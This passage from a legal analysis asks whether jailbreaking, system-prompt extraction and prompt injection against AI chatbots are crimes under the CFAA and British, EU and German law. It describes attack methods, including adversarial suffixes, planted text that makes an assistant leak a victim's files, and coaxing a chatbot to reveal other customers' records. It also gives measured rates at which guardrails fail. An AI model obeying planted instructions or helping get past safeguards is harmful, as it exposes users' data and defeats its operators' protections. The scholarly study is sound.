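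Some output fits the definition better. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, occasionally private ones, and that text existed before the user asked for it. Where a filter checks finished answers, as Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, a blocked answer exists on the server, at least briefly. If a user gets such an answer past the filter by disguising it, a prosecutor could argue that the user took information the provider was withholding. The prosecutor couldn't argue this where the model itself refuses, because the model has not written the forbidden answer.

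### What the wording of a prompt can prove

The prosecution must show that the user meant to go beyond their authorization. In Kilovaty's example, researchers asked a model for a social media post encouraging drunk driving, and it refused. They then added a string of letters and symbols designed to defeat the refusal, and the model wrote the post. Nobody types a string like that by accident, so a jury could reasonably infer intent from it.

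Kilovaty accepts that ordinary users sometimes get past a guardrail without trying, and the wording of a prompt is weaker evidence of intent for other kinds of jailbreak. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention some that use persuasion and some that use languages with little training text. A person who speaks one of those languages might ask a chemistry question in it and get an answer the model would refuse to give in English. Their prompt could be identical to a jailbreaker's. A record of repeated refusals, each followed by a new version of the request, would be stronger evidence, but a network administrator would leave the same record if an overcautious filter kept blocking a legitimate question.

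Since the prosecution would not have to prove a harmful purpose, a good motive would not be a defence. A tester who plans to report the flaw to the provider has the same legal intent as someone who plans to exploit it.

The defendant might have more success with the First Amendment, since a prompt in plain English is writing. Kilovaty agrees that the law may protect some manipulation of AI as speech. Siva Kumar and colleagues point to a dispute over a conference talk by MIT students on how to ride the subway for free. The Massachusetts transit authority claimed that the talk would violate the CFAA's damage provision, which covers sending a "program, information, code, or command". At a hearing, the judge suggested that this list meant something more technical than a talk to an audience, but the case settled before he wrote an opinion.

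Courts give less free speech protection to words that work like computer code, and a prompt designed to produce a known result from a model arguably works that way. So Kilovaty's SQL analogy is stronger, and the free speech defence weaker, when a prompt looks like a database command than when it looks like an ordinary request.

### Reasons to punish the jailbreak itself

Kilovaty worries most about output that someone can use immediately, such as malicious code. Suppose investigators learn that a subscriber has obtained such code but hasn't run it. Without an offence of jailbreaking, they may have to wait until the subscriber attacks someone, or prove that the subscriber was preparing a particular crime. Making the jailbreak an offence would let them step in sooner. The evidence may well exist, because the conversation takes place on the provider's servers. David C advises operators to log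 enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include full inputs and outputs. He also notes that attackers will probably need to refine their attempts, so their failed attempts can reveal them early.

Kilovaty also argues that providers cannot realistically protect their systems completely. David C's pessimism about a technical fix supports this argument, though it undermines the SQL analogy. If engineers can't solve the problem, there is more reason to ask whether criminal law can reduce it.

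The history of SQL injection gives only modest reason to expect deterrence to work. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites because a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better defaults and methods. He does not mention prosecutions as a cause. Deterrence may also work worst on the people Kilovaty is most concerned about. Someone planning to empty a stranger's bank account already risks prison for the theft, while the threat of a misdemeanor might well deter a curious hobbyist or a careful researcher.

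Kilovaty says AI platforms will have to improve their own security, and he doesn't present criminal law as a "silver bullet". *Hacking Generative AI* also proposes ways to separate serious manipulation from less serious cases, so that prosecutors pursue only a limited set of dangerous ones. That would make the theory more tolerable in practice, but the elements of the offence would still cover the drunk-driving post as well as the malware. A company that could show the required loss could also bring a civil suit over conduct that prosecutors chose not to pursue.

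The $5,000 felony threshold doesn't separate serious cases from minor ones well, because harmless customer records might be worth far more than malware. If a court valued an answer at what the provider charged for it, nearly every jailbreak would fall below the threshold, but a valuation based on what criminals would pay might be very different. Kilovaty suggests that the law may eventually need to consider how dangerous the information is. For now, prosecutors seeking a felony conviction would do better to prove that the user acted for private gain or to further another crime.

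Other lawyers have made similar comparisons. Millendorf, of the law firm Foley & Lardner, wrote in March 2026 that prompt injection is in one sense "the same as all other hacking", because it gets an AI to do something its makers did not design it for or tried to prevent. That's a reasonable description of the technique, but a court couldn't use it to determine which part of the computer was closed to a paying customer.

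### The theory applied to the four cases

On Kilovaty's view, the account holder in Case 1 commits an offence by deliberately getting past the refusal, but prosecutors should act only if the answer was dangerous. The Justice Department's guidance would probably rule out a charge, because it's hard to find any area of the computer that was wholly off limits to this user.

Case 2 fits the theory much better, because a court could regard the hidden system prompt as a separate area, and its text was already in the computer. The medical AI company OpenEvidence has sued a competitor over conduct of this kind. The user in Case 2 still only persuades the model to repeat the text, so the result depends on whether a court requires the user to have entered that area. The claim would be weak if the provider published its system prompt.

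In Case 3, the stolen key is enough for liability, with or without a jailbreak. Even an answer that the model gives to every customer would be information obtained through unauthorized access. Kerr reaches the same result for someone who intercepts a login cookie, data that keeps a person signed in to a website, because the cookie works as a temporary password.

The SQL analogy is most persuasive in Case 4, where the assistant treats material as a command when it should only read it, and discloses private files. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an attacker can trick a program with extensive permissions into using those permissions on the attacker's behalf. The assistant in Case 4 has permission to open the victim's files, and the attacker does not. In Case 1, the user is not using anyone else's permission to see private data.

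The obstacle is still that the victim, not the attacker, seems to be accessing the files. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider treating the victim as the attacker's tool, but call this a novel theory that courts might reject. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (2026), adds that the assistant uses valid credentials, so nobody bypasses an access restriction.

Khanna wants Congress to extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's objectives. This change would cover Case 4 but not Case 1, where the user gets what they asked for.

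Courts might also be able to apply the existing statute to the attacker. A commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest notes that the judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* left open whether an AI company's control over an agent could, on different facts, count as entering a website's servers. It argues that the company should normally share its user's authorization, unless the agent has stopped acting for the user and started acting for the company. The same reasoning could apply to an attacker whose planted text takes over the assistant. A court could then find that the attacker, not the victim, had accessed the files, and the victim's permission to open them would be no defence.

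## The case that jailbreaking is at most a breach of contract

On the opposing view, a customer who jailbreaks a model has misused a service they had a right to use, but has not hacked it. The provider can close the account and perhaps sue for breach of its terms. Park and Albert, as quoted in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), say that someone who uses only public resources, or resources they can access with their own valid credentials, does not violate the CFAA. The same paper calls the statute's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question", so applying this rule to jailbreaks takes further argument.

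### Attacks on machine learning before *Van Buren*

In 2020, the year before *Van Buren*, Siva Kumar and colleagues examined eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems, most of them against a paid service that customers query over the internet. Appeals courts still disagreed about the CFAA, so the researchers tested each attack against two readings of the law. On the narrow reading, a customer exceeds authorized access only by getting around a technological barrier, while on the broad one, breaking the terms of service can be enough.

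On the narrow reading, six of the eight attacks do not violate § 1030(a)(2). In one, researchers added noise to X-ray images so that a system classified abnormal ones as normal. In another, researchers copied commercial models with more than 80% accuracy, for less than $3, by querying them and learning from the answers. Others reveal facts about the training data, corrupt what a model learns from its users, or get a model to do a job its makers never intended. In all six, the attacker sends input without bypassing any barrier. The two exceptions are tampering with a model on its way to the people who download it and exploiting bugs in the software it runs on.

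Under the broad reading, only the X-ray type of trick was clearly lawful. Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and it largely did, so breaking a rule about how to use an open service is no longer an offence by itself.

These results don't apply directly to jailbreaks. The service in the 2020 analysis answered every query, so the attacker had no barrier to get past. A chatbot with a classifier in front of it has something that resembles a barrier.

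The attack closest to a jailbreak was making a model do a task it wasn't intended for, such as getting an image classifier to count squares. The 2020 paper found that this likely violates the damage provision because the queries impair the system's integrity. That reasoning is hard to accept, since the classifier works as before for everyone else.

Kendra Albert, one of the paper's authors, compared these attacks to the card game Go Fish, where players ask each other for cards. The attacks "don't require getting access to any area of a computer", Albert said in SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning’s square peg*.

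### Prompt attacks type by type

Three of the four authors returned to the subject in 2024 with *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* The Supreme Court had by then taken the side they hoped for in *Van Buren*, but Siva Kumar and colleagues were now less sure that a customer's prompts were lawful. The decision made liability depend on which "areas" of a computer a user may access, and nobody knew what those areas were in a language model. Their conclusions vary with who delivers the prompt and what it does.

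| Prompt attack | Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2) | Damage, § 1030(a)(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no permission to use the service extracts information | Unlawful | Unlikely |
| An account holder extracts information | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Planted text extracts information through another user | Doubtful, because the other user does the accessing and doesn't mean to | Unlikely |
| An account holder disrupts the service or changes it for others | Doubtful, and only if they also obtain information | Likely |
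| Planted text disrupts the service or changes it for others | Doubtful | Possible, but intent is hard to prove |

A prompt probably counts as a transmission under the damage provision, which one court read to include anything a person sends to make a computer act. But courts generally don't treat the mere disclosure of information as damage. A user who extracts a system prompt, or even private training data, exposes confidential information but doesn't change the computer. The 2024 paper suggests that an outsider might still be liable for the owner's response costs alone under one of the provision's lesser branches, but this looks like a mistake because that branch requires both damage and loss.

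Prompts can cause damage, however, when they interfere with other people's use. In *Pulte Homes*, the Sixth Circuit found damage where a union's campaign of calls and emails left a company less able to send and receive its own. By that standard, an account holder causes damage if their prompt knocks a chatbot offline or corrupts the answers other customers get. A prosecutor may still struggle to prove that the prompt caused a lasting change, because models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't foresee. The 2024 paper is also more cautious than the 2020 one about repurposing a model, and says it could be damage if it affects other users too.

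An ordinary jailbreak affects no other users. The account holder who extracts a refused answer is therefore left with the doubtful question of authorization.

### Whether refused output is part of the computer

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that *Van Buren* ended CFAA claims based only on a public website's terms. They also think it is "a stretch" to call it hacking when a user gets a model to produce content its maker wanted to block. The user has only asked a question that the model answered, without faking a password. Using the output to break into another company's site may be a crime, but writing the prompt is not.

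Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The account holder may send any prompt. The terms may forbid some requests, but the input box accepts them all, and a limit on the purposes for which someone uses an open system did not count against Van Buren.
2. The same model answers every prompt. A soup recipe and a piece of malware come from the same parameters, and the provider doesn't reserve some of those parameters for other people.
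3. The refused answer is not stored anywhere. Van Buren could open a licence plate record because it already existed, whereas the model composes its answer after the user asks.
4. The user therefore never goes from an open area into a closed one. They get something the provider didn't want to give them, but they get it through access the provider did give them.

The first step holds only if courts keep reading *Van Buren* as a case about barriers and not contracts. The second describes how providers usually build their services, but they could build them differently. If a provider kept a less restricted model for vetted customers behind a separate log-in, an ordinary customer who got into that model would clearly have entered a closed area.

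Henderson and Lemley cite a finding that removing just 3% of a model's parameters can strip out its safeguards. The finding concerns the parameters that make the model refuse. It doesn't show that the forbidden answers are stored in a separate part of the model, so it doesn't undermine the second step.

One of Henderson and Lemley's examples also proves less than it seems to. They imagine someone who downloads an image generator, removes its filter for sexual content and makes intimate pictures of a person without consent. They are surely right that this is misuse of something the user already has, because the whole model is on the user's own machine. But a chatbot's customer has only an account, and the model stays on the provider's servers, so the example cannot show that every part of those servers is open to the customer.

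### The reply that the provider closed the gate

A provider would answer that it did close off the output with code. A classifier that blocks a prompt is code, so Henderson and Lemley are too quick to say that jailbreaking does not bypass "actual code restrictions". Siva Kumar and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that "off limits" in *Van Buren* could refer to a simple safety filter as well as a log-in check.

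Henderson and Lemley also stress how weak guardrails are. Users sometimes get past them by accident, by changing their wording slightly or customizing a model with the provider's own tools. In one experiment they cite, customizing ChatGPT through OpenAI's service removed its safeguards for less than a dollar. But weakness alone is a poor defence, since someone who guesses that a stranger's password is "password" has still broken in.

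A better answer is that a guardrail, unlike a password, screens requests rather than people. The test in *Van Buren* is whether a particular person may enter a particular area, and the provider would have trouble naming an area that a jailbreaking customer could not enter. Even if it said that only its own staff may use the model without filters, it would have to show that the customer reached that version, and a jailbreaker reaches the same filtered service as everyone else.

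This answer is weaker against a filter that checks the model's completed outputs, because the blocked text already exists on the server, so the third step of the argument fails. The user can still argue that they never entered anything, but the court would then have to prefer the passage in *Van Buren* about entering an area over the one about obtaining information located there. It would also be odd if guilt depended on whether the filter runs before or after the model, which the user usually can't see.

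### Vagueness, lenity and free speech

The Constitution requires a criminal law to be clear enough that ordinary people can tell what it forbids and prosecutors can't apply it as they please. If refused output were off limits, users would need to know which output that was, but providers don't publish a list. Users can't reliably work it out from refusals, because training only makes refusals likely and some filters deliberately block harmless requests. Written terms don't settle the matter either. Henderson and Lemley found that models would give medical, legal and financial advice of a kind their makers' terms restricted.

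Vagueness is a better defense for a casual user than for a determined one, since someone who keeps rewording a refused request can hardly claim to have had no warning. A court would probably respond to vagueness by reading the statute narrowly rather than striking it down.

The rule of lenity helps the determined jailbreaker more, because it depends on whether the statute is unclear, not on what the defendant knew. Judges normally apply it only when a law's text, structure and purpose leave real doubt. The 2024 paper is good evidence of such doubt, since three specialists found support for opposite results in the same Supreme Court opinion. The Ninth Circuit used lenity in *Nosal* and again in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil suit, so a provider suing a jailbreaker in that circuit would face the same rule as a prosecutor. A judge who thought *Van Buren* already settled the question, in either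 direction, would not consider lenity.

A free speech defence is less certain. Siva Kumar and colleagues think a court would apply at least intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They doubt that a damage claim over a plain English request to disregard instructions would survive. A defendant could also ask the court to read the CFAA more narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem.

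However, First Amendment challenges to the CFAA have had little success. The Second Circuit has also denied protection to instructions that people are meant to follow without using their own judgment, and a prosecutor could argue that instructions to a machine are unprotected for the same reason. A First Amendment defence is even weaker against a charge under § 1030(a)(2), which punishes access and doesn't mention sending information or commands.

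### Suspending accounts and suing for breach

A provider can suspend an account without going to court. OpenAI banned a developer whose chatbot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and in 2024 it threatened to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. Henderson and Lemley point out that suspension depends on monitoring, which may mean reading confidential conversations.

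Suspending a user can also make hacking law relevant again. Henderson and Lemley expect claims against people who get around a log-in to be more likely to succeed than claims based on terms alone. Someone who borrows a friend's account after a ban closely resembles Power Ventures, which kept accessing Facebook after receiving its cease-and-desist letter. The case is less clear if the banned user signs up again with a new email address, because almost anyone can open an account.

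To sue for breach, the provider first needs a contract. Most American courts will enforce a website's terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them, and Henderson and Lemley think the large AI companies can easily meet this standard. Anthropic made users accept its terms before opening an account. OpenAI put a link to its terms on ChatGPT's home screen and, in October 2024, still let people use a version without logging in. According to Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), very few users read such terms, and fewer understand their legal effect. But failing to read or understand the terms seldom releases a user from the contract.

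The terms also have to forbid what the user did. Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were. The same prompt could therefore breach one company's contract but not another's. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama 3.2 models is unusually direct in forbidding any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".

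Even a clear term may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far this rule, called preemption, applies to contracts. The Seventh Circuit ruled in 1996 that it almost never does. In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had relied on its terms to sue Google for copying song lyrics that Genius didn't own. A California judge rejected similar claims by X against the scraping company Bright Data in 2024, reasoning that X was trying to create a private copyright system.

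AI companies are in a position similar to Genius's, since they probably own no copyright in what their models write. Henderson and Lemley think bans on using output to train a rival model are the terms most likely to be unenforceable. They think terms against harmful use are more likely to be enforceable, because those terms protect privacy or public safety and have less to do with copying. A ban on bypassing safeguards seems to belong with the harmful-use terms, unless the provider is using it to keep out a competitor.

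A provider that wins a breach of contract suit may recover little money. In Case 1 the customer has paid the usual price for an answer, and it's hard to say what the provider lost. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be difficult to establish, and in 2024 they knew of no model maker that had gone to court over its harmful-use terms. They suggest that AI companies are reluctant to sue partly because they have themselves collected training data from websites, possibly against those sites' terms, and a ruling that made terms easier to enforce could be used against them.

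Other civil claims add little to a contract claim. In California, trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's belongings, requires actual injury to the computer or to the owner's rights in it, and a jailbreak causes none. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses of AI directly than let each company write its own prohibitions. Many such uses, including defamation and generating child sexual abuse material, are already illegal.

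### The contract view applied to the four cases

In Case 1, the account holder has at most broken the terms of service. The provider can close the account, and prosecutors can charge any crime the user commits with the answer. A user who never logged in and had no real notice of the terms may not have breached them.

Case 2 is harder for this view because the system prompt existed before the user asked for it. The user can argue that the provider's own software had already put those instructions into the conversation for the model to use, so the user didn't have to enter another area to get them. A court could still treat hidden text as off limits. The provider may also claim that the prompt was a trade secret, but Henderson and Lemley note that trade secret law permits reverse engineering, and that a claim over material shared with the public depends on an enforceable promise of secrecy.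 OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway, over conduct of this kind, and Pathway has asked the court to dismiss the case.

Nobody on this side of the debate defends using the stolen key in Case 3. A false name on an open sign-up form is closer to the dating profiles that worried Kozinski, and would normally be only a breach of the terms.

The contract view helps least in Case 4, because the attacker never agreed to anyone's terms and there is no contract to enforce. If the planted text only extracts files, it doesn't cause damage under § 1030(a)(5) either, which leaves the gap that Khanna wants Congress to close. The four-step argument is about customers who send their own prompts and receive the answers in their own accounts, so someone who accepts it for Case 1 can consistently want Congress to make Case 4 a crime.

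## The case for counting only some jailbreaks

Anyone who sees Case 1 as a broken contract and Case 4 as hacking needs a rule that separates them. The rule could depend on what the prompt reaches, so that getting a stranger's files is a crime but getting a newly written answer is not. It could also depend on how strong the barrier was, or on what the user wanted and what the model produced. These rules often give different results for the same jailbreak. A court could adopt a rule based on what the prompt reaches under *Van Buren* as it stands, but a rule based on the user's purpose would probably need a new statute.

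### What the prompt reaches

The prompt in Case 1 reaches only the model, which the account holder is allowed to use, while the prompt in Case 4 reaches another person's files. A judge applying a rule based on what a prompt reaches would mainly need to know who was allowed to see the material, and most computer systems record that.

Some jailbreaks fall between these two cases, because companies connect chatbots to their own databases. Suppose an airline's chatbot can look up bookings, and a passenger talks it into showing someone else's itinerary. As in Case 1, the passenger has an account, types the prompt and receives the reply, but the reply contains another person's stored record. Under a rule about reach, this is hacking. It is easier to prosecute than Case 4, because the passenger is clearly the one using the airline's computers.

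The airline may have given the chatbot a log-in that opens every booking and relied on the system prompt to restrict each passenger to their own. The passenger could then argue that no code blocked access to the other bookings. Van Buren's licence plate database had no internal barriers either, but he had permission to open every record in it, while the passenger had permission to see only their own bookings. The airline's carelessness looks more like that of a shop that leaves its database open to SQL injection, and it shouldn't excuse the person who exploits it.

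The same reasoning applies to tools. If the passenger gets the chatbot to issue a refund that only staff may approve, they have used a power they don't have themselves. The CFAA's fraud provision, which prosecutors used against Nosal, might fit this case better than § 1030(a)(2), since the passenger wants money rather than information.

Case 2 is the awkward one because the hidden text belongs to the operator, not to another customer. A cautious court might protect that text only if the operator had done more than tell the model not to repeat it. If the operator had put a database password in the system prompt, it might still be doubtful whether reading the password was a violation, but using it to open the database would be as clear a violation as using the stolen key in Case 3.

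### Tiers for vetted users

Some providers reserve certain abilities for people they have checked. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals whose legitimate work the company's filters might block. OpenAI says individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only part of the programme. Approved users must still follow OpenAI's policies, which forbid uses such as stealing data and deploying malware.

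The provider of a tier like this checks who someone is as well as what they type, which matters for the false identity in Case 3. Kerr notes that the rules of physical trespass depend on the place. Anyone can walk into a flower shop during opening hours, but courts have held that entering a home under false pretences is trespass. A chatbot that accepts any name and email address resembles the shop, while a tier that admits only verified security professionals is more like the shop's back room, which Kerr uses as an example of a closed space inside an open one.

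The impostor could reply that the provider reviewed and approved the application and issued a genuine log-in. A court would have to decide whether permission obtained by lying is valid. The provider's case would be much stronger if it had checked documents than if it had only asked applicants to tick a box saying they worked in security.

A customer might also jailbreak the public model and get an answer that only vetted users are supposed to receive. Officials worried about something close to this after the reported jailbreak of Fable 5. In such a case, the provider has a list of the users allowed to have the answer, so it can argue much more convincingly that the answer was off limits to this customer. In an ordinary jailbreak, the provider struggles to name anyone allowed to have the refused answer.

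Still, if the provider's software treated the customer as an ordinary customer throughout, it would be hard to say they entered the vetted tier, because they got the answer from the public model. The distinction is weaker if the vetted tier is only the same model with some filters switched off for approved accounts. Even then, rewording a question does not defeat an identity check, as changing an account's status to "approved" would.

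### Speed bumps and real barriers

Kerr contrasts a "speed bump" with a "real barrier", and Kilovaty asks how good a guardrail's code would have to be to count as a barrier. The question mistakenly assumes that Kerr is measuring strength, though the words naturally suggest it.

Kerr thinks trespass law depends on shared understandings about what invades someone's private space. Those understandings are not yet settled online, so he wants judges to choose the most sensible rules. He treats the web as open by default, because a web server normally answers anyone who sends it a request. An owner who wants the protection of criminal law has to require authentication, a check that the visitor is the particular person with a right to enter.

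Kerr treats every other barrier as a speed bump, however troublesome. His examples include a newspaper's cookie-based limit on free articles, which readers can reset by clearing their cookies, and web addresses that are very hard to guess. In *United States v. Auernheimer*, the defendant helped design a program that guessed serial numbers in AT&T's web addresses and collected information from more than 100,000 of those addresses. The appeals court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Kerr would have reversed it because AT&T had put the pages on the open web without requiring a login.

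A hard-to-guess web address and the cookie that keeps someone logged in can both be long strings of characters. Kerr calls only the cookie a barrier, because people understand it to identify a user. He admits that this distinction depends on social understanding and can't be drawn from the technology alone.

Not all judges agree with Kerr. When the company 3Taps changed its IP addresses to get around a block by Craigslist, Judge Charles Breyer called the block imperfect but "a real barrier" and found the access unauthorized. Kerr responds that "Judge Breyer is wrong", since people's IP addresses change all the time in normal use.

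Among Kerr's examples, the closest to a guardrail is a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks visitors to type distorted letters to show they are human. Kerr considers it a close case but concludes that using a program to solve the puzzle is not trespass, because the site shows everyone the code and invites them in. The provider of an AI model has a stronger argument in one respect, because it does not tell users what wording will get past a guardrail. But a guardrail, like a CAPTCHA, does not check who the user is.

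Kerr once favoured a broader test based on getting around restrictions in code, but gave it up because it proved vague. Errata Security (2015), a security blog, quotes a statutory amendment it attributes to him that would make it an offence "to circumvent technological access barriers to a computer or data". A filter that holds back a finished answer could plausibly be a barrier to "data", so Kilovaty's theory fits that wording much better than it fits the authentication test Kerr adopted a year later.

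Under the authentication test, Case 1 is not a crime, and Case 2 probably isn't either. Using the stolen key in Case 3 is a crime. Case 4 probably is too, because Kerr counts exploiting a security flaw to get around authentication as unauthorized access, and the victim's log-in protects the files. A rule about reach would give almost the same results. The two rules differ when an owner leaves other people's data unguarded. If the airline's chatbot required no log-in and gave out bookings to anyone who asked cleverly enough, getting them that way would be hacking under a rule about reach, while Kerr's treatment of *Auernheimer* suggests he would blame the airline.

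### How well guardrails hold

A legislature could still choose to punish only people who get past a barrier that is hard to defeat. *What is a Security Mechanism?* (2019), an article on Columbia University's computer science website, asks whether the effort needed to get past a measure should matter in law, and whether that threshold should change as technology improves. It leaves both questions open. Measurements of guardrails give some idea of what such a rule would involve.

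The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a technique that was already public. For another, released six months later, experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new technique. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

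Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend best. The institute usually found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted. The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered most.

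In early 2025, Anthropic tested its own filters, aimed mainly at questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, on 10,000 artificial prompts based on known jailbreaking methods. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for a newer version, the one that withstood 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak.

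That is a low rate, but on a service handling 100 million requests a day it would mean 50,000 refusals, many of them to people with legitimate questions. The figures also can't be compared directly with the British ones, because a success rate depends on which prompts the testers choose and a count of hours depends on who is trying. If a statute required a "strong" safeguard, each side in a trial could probably find a measurement that supported its case.

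### A barrier that works by chance

A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer the identical prompt a minute later. Suppose a guardrail lets a particular request through 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of getting the answer at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at the 35th attempt. A user could make 35 attempts just by pressing the "try again" button.

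It's hard to say what barrier that user has broken. Guessing a password also depends on luck, and it was illegal when the Morris worm did it. But a password check gives the same result every time someone enters the same password, and the owner can say exactly who is supposed to know the right one. A guardrail refuses usually but not always, and there is no right prompt that only certain people are supposed to know.

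At the same 2% failure rate, a million people who each ask once will receive about 20,000 answers that the provider meant to withhold. The people who receive them are not criminals under the CFAA, which punishes only intentional acts. Whether a user is guilty therefore depends mostly on intent and very little on the strength of the guardrail.

Any threshold also has to specify whose effort counts. An expert may spend seven hours finding a jailbreak and then publish it, and a teenager can then paste it into a chat window in seconds. If the law counts each user's own effort, the person who copies the jailbreak is at less legal risk than the person who discovered it. If it counts the typical effort, the same prompt might be a crime before publication and lawful afterwards, perhaps only until the provider fixes the flaw, and users would have no way of knowing whether it was lawful when they used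 it.

In Case 1, a strength rule could make it a crime to get biological weapons advice from a well-guarded model but not from a badly guarded one, though the advice might be equally dangerous. In Case 2, the barrier is often only an instruction to the model, so most extractions would be lawful. The rule does worst in Case 4, where the attacker would escape liability if the victim's assistant had poor defences, even though the victim did not build them and probably could not have assessed them.

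### British, European and German law

Other countries have had to decide whether hacking requires a broken security measure, and they have reached different answers.

In Britain, the prosecution need not prove that the defendant got past a barrier. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and lacks the consent of someone who does.

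This wording suits Case 4 far better than the CFAA does. The attacker only has to make a computer do something with the intention of getting at the victim's files, and does not have to access them personally. Planting text that triggers someone else's assistant seems to meet that requirement.

Case 1 is less certain. Prosecutors would have to show that the provider's consent covered ordinary prompts but not jailbreaks. They would not have to show that a refused answer was stored anywhere, because running a program counts as access under the British act. In 1997 an English court held that police officers who obtained vehicle records from the police computer for private reasons had not committed the offence. The result was much like *Van Buren*, but the House of Lords later criticised the English court's reasoning. A British jailbreaker who had just read a refusal would find it harder than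 an American to argue that the statute could not apply.

The European Union takes the opposite approach. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right to all or part of an information system "where committed by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. According to the directive's preamble, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. Member states may criminalise more than the directive requires.

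A guardrail is a safety measure, but lawyers could dispute whether it is also a security measure against access, as they already do in the United States. The exception for minor cases would at least let a country ignore the rude poem. In Case 4, a prosecutor would have to show that tricking the assistant infringed the security around the victim's account, even though the assistant was properly logged in.

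Section 202a of the German Criminal Code is stricter still about the offender's conduct. It applies to someone who overcomes special security against unauthorised access and so obtains access to data not intended for them. The maximum sentence is three years. The data must be stored or in transmission, which again makes the law hard to apply to an answer the model has yet to write. A provider would also have to argue that an answer written for the user's own account was not intended for that user.

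Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2020 that overcoming a safeguard must typically take more than trivial time or technical effort, whatever the particular offender's skills. This test would cover a teenager who pastes in a jailbreak that took an expert hours to find, but probably not someone who gets past a refusal by pressing "try again".

The threshold can still be low in practice. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a company's customer database with a password he had found in plain text inside its software. He needed almost no skill, but the database was password-protected and the data belonged to other people. Kerr's authentication test would probably treat that password as a barrier too, so Germany's effort requirement did little to narrow the offence in this case.

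### Purpose and output

If guardrails turn out to be the wrong kind of barrier, Kilovaty suggests that the law might need a new approach to authorization that focuses more on the user's state of mind and the content the model generates. For malicious code, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material, he thinks the nature of the content matters more than whether the guardrails were a good enough barrier.

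An American court could not easily adopt this under the present statute, because *Van Buren* rejected the idea that a bad purpose makes permitted access unauthorized. Purpose can raise the penalty once a prosecutor has proved the basic offence, but it can't replace proof that the access was unauthorized. British law uses purpose in the same way. Section 2 of the Computer Misuse Act provides a longer sentence for someone who commits the section 1 offence to commit a further serious crime.

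Other scholars would put more weight on the defendant's mental state. Sacharoff, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review* before *Van Buren*, argues that courts have concentrated too much on the meaning of "without authorization" and neglected the mental element. Thaw proposes that Congress rewrite that element to reduce the risk of criminalising too much. Such changes would help people who bypass a guardrail by accident or don't realise they lack permission, but would do less for someone who knows the model has refused and whose only defence is that the answer was harmless.

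Legislatures can avoid the problem by punishing the output directly, and they often have. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Steptoe, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, lists several Texas laws enacted the same year that cover artificial intimate images, obscene material that appears to show a child, and financial exploitation using generated media or phishing messages. Penalties can be heavy, and the news site Forkast reports that a Florida teacher who used AI to generate child sexual abuse material was sentenced to 135 years.

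These offences have an advantage over any version of hacking law because they also cover people who strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Those people have not accessed anyone else's computer, but a law against making certain images applies to them as much as to someone who jailbreaks a commercial service.

Malware is a harder case because Kilovaty wants investigators to be able to act before anyone uses it. British law already allows this. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to obtain a program or data intending to use it for hacking or computer damage. Article 7 of the EU directive requires a similar offence for tools designed mainly for such crimes. American federal law has no general equivalent. A statute like Britain's would cover Kilovaty's subscriber who has obtained malicious code but not yet run it, without making every jailbreak a crime. Prosecutors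 would have to prove what the subscriber planned to do, which is harder than proving a jailbreak, but this requirement protects people who only wanted to study the code.

Dangerous instructions are a harder case in the United States. Federal law punishes people who teach bomb-making with the intent that someone use the lesson for a violent crime. The offence does not cover people who receive the lesson, including users who coax it out of a model. Britain goes further by making it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, though a reasonable excuse is a defence. A similar American law would face serious free speech objections, since much of this information is in libraries.

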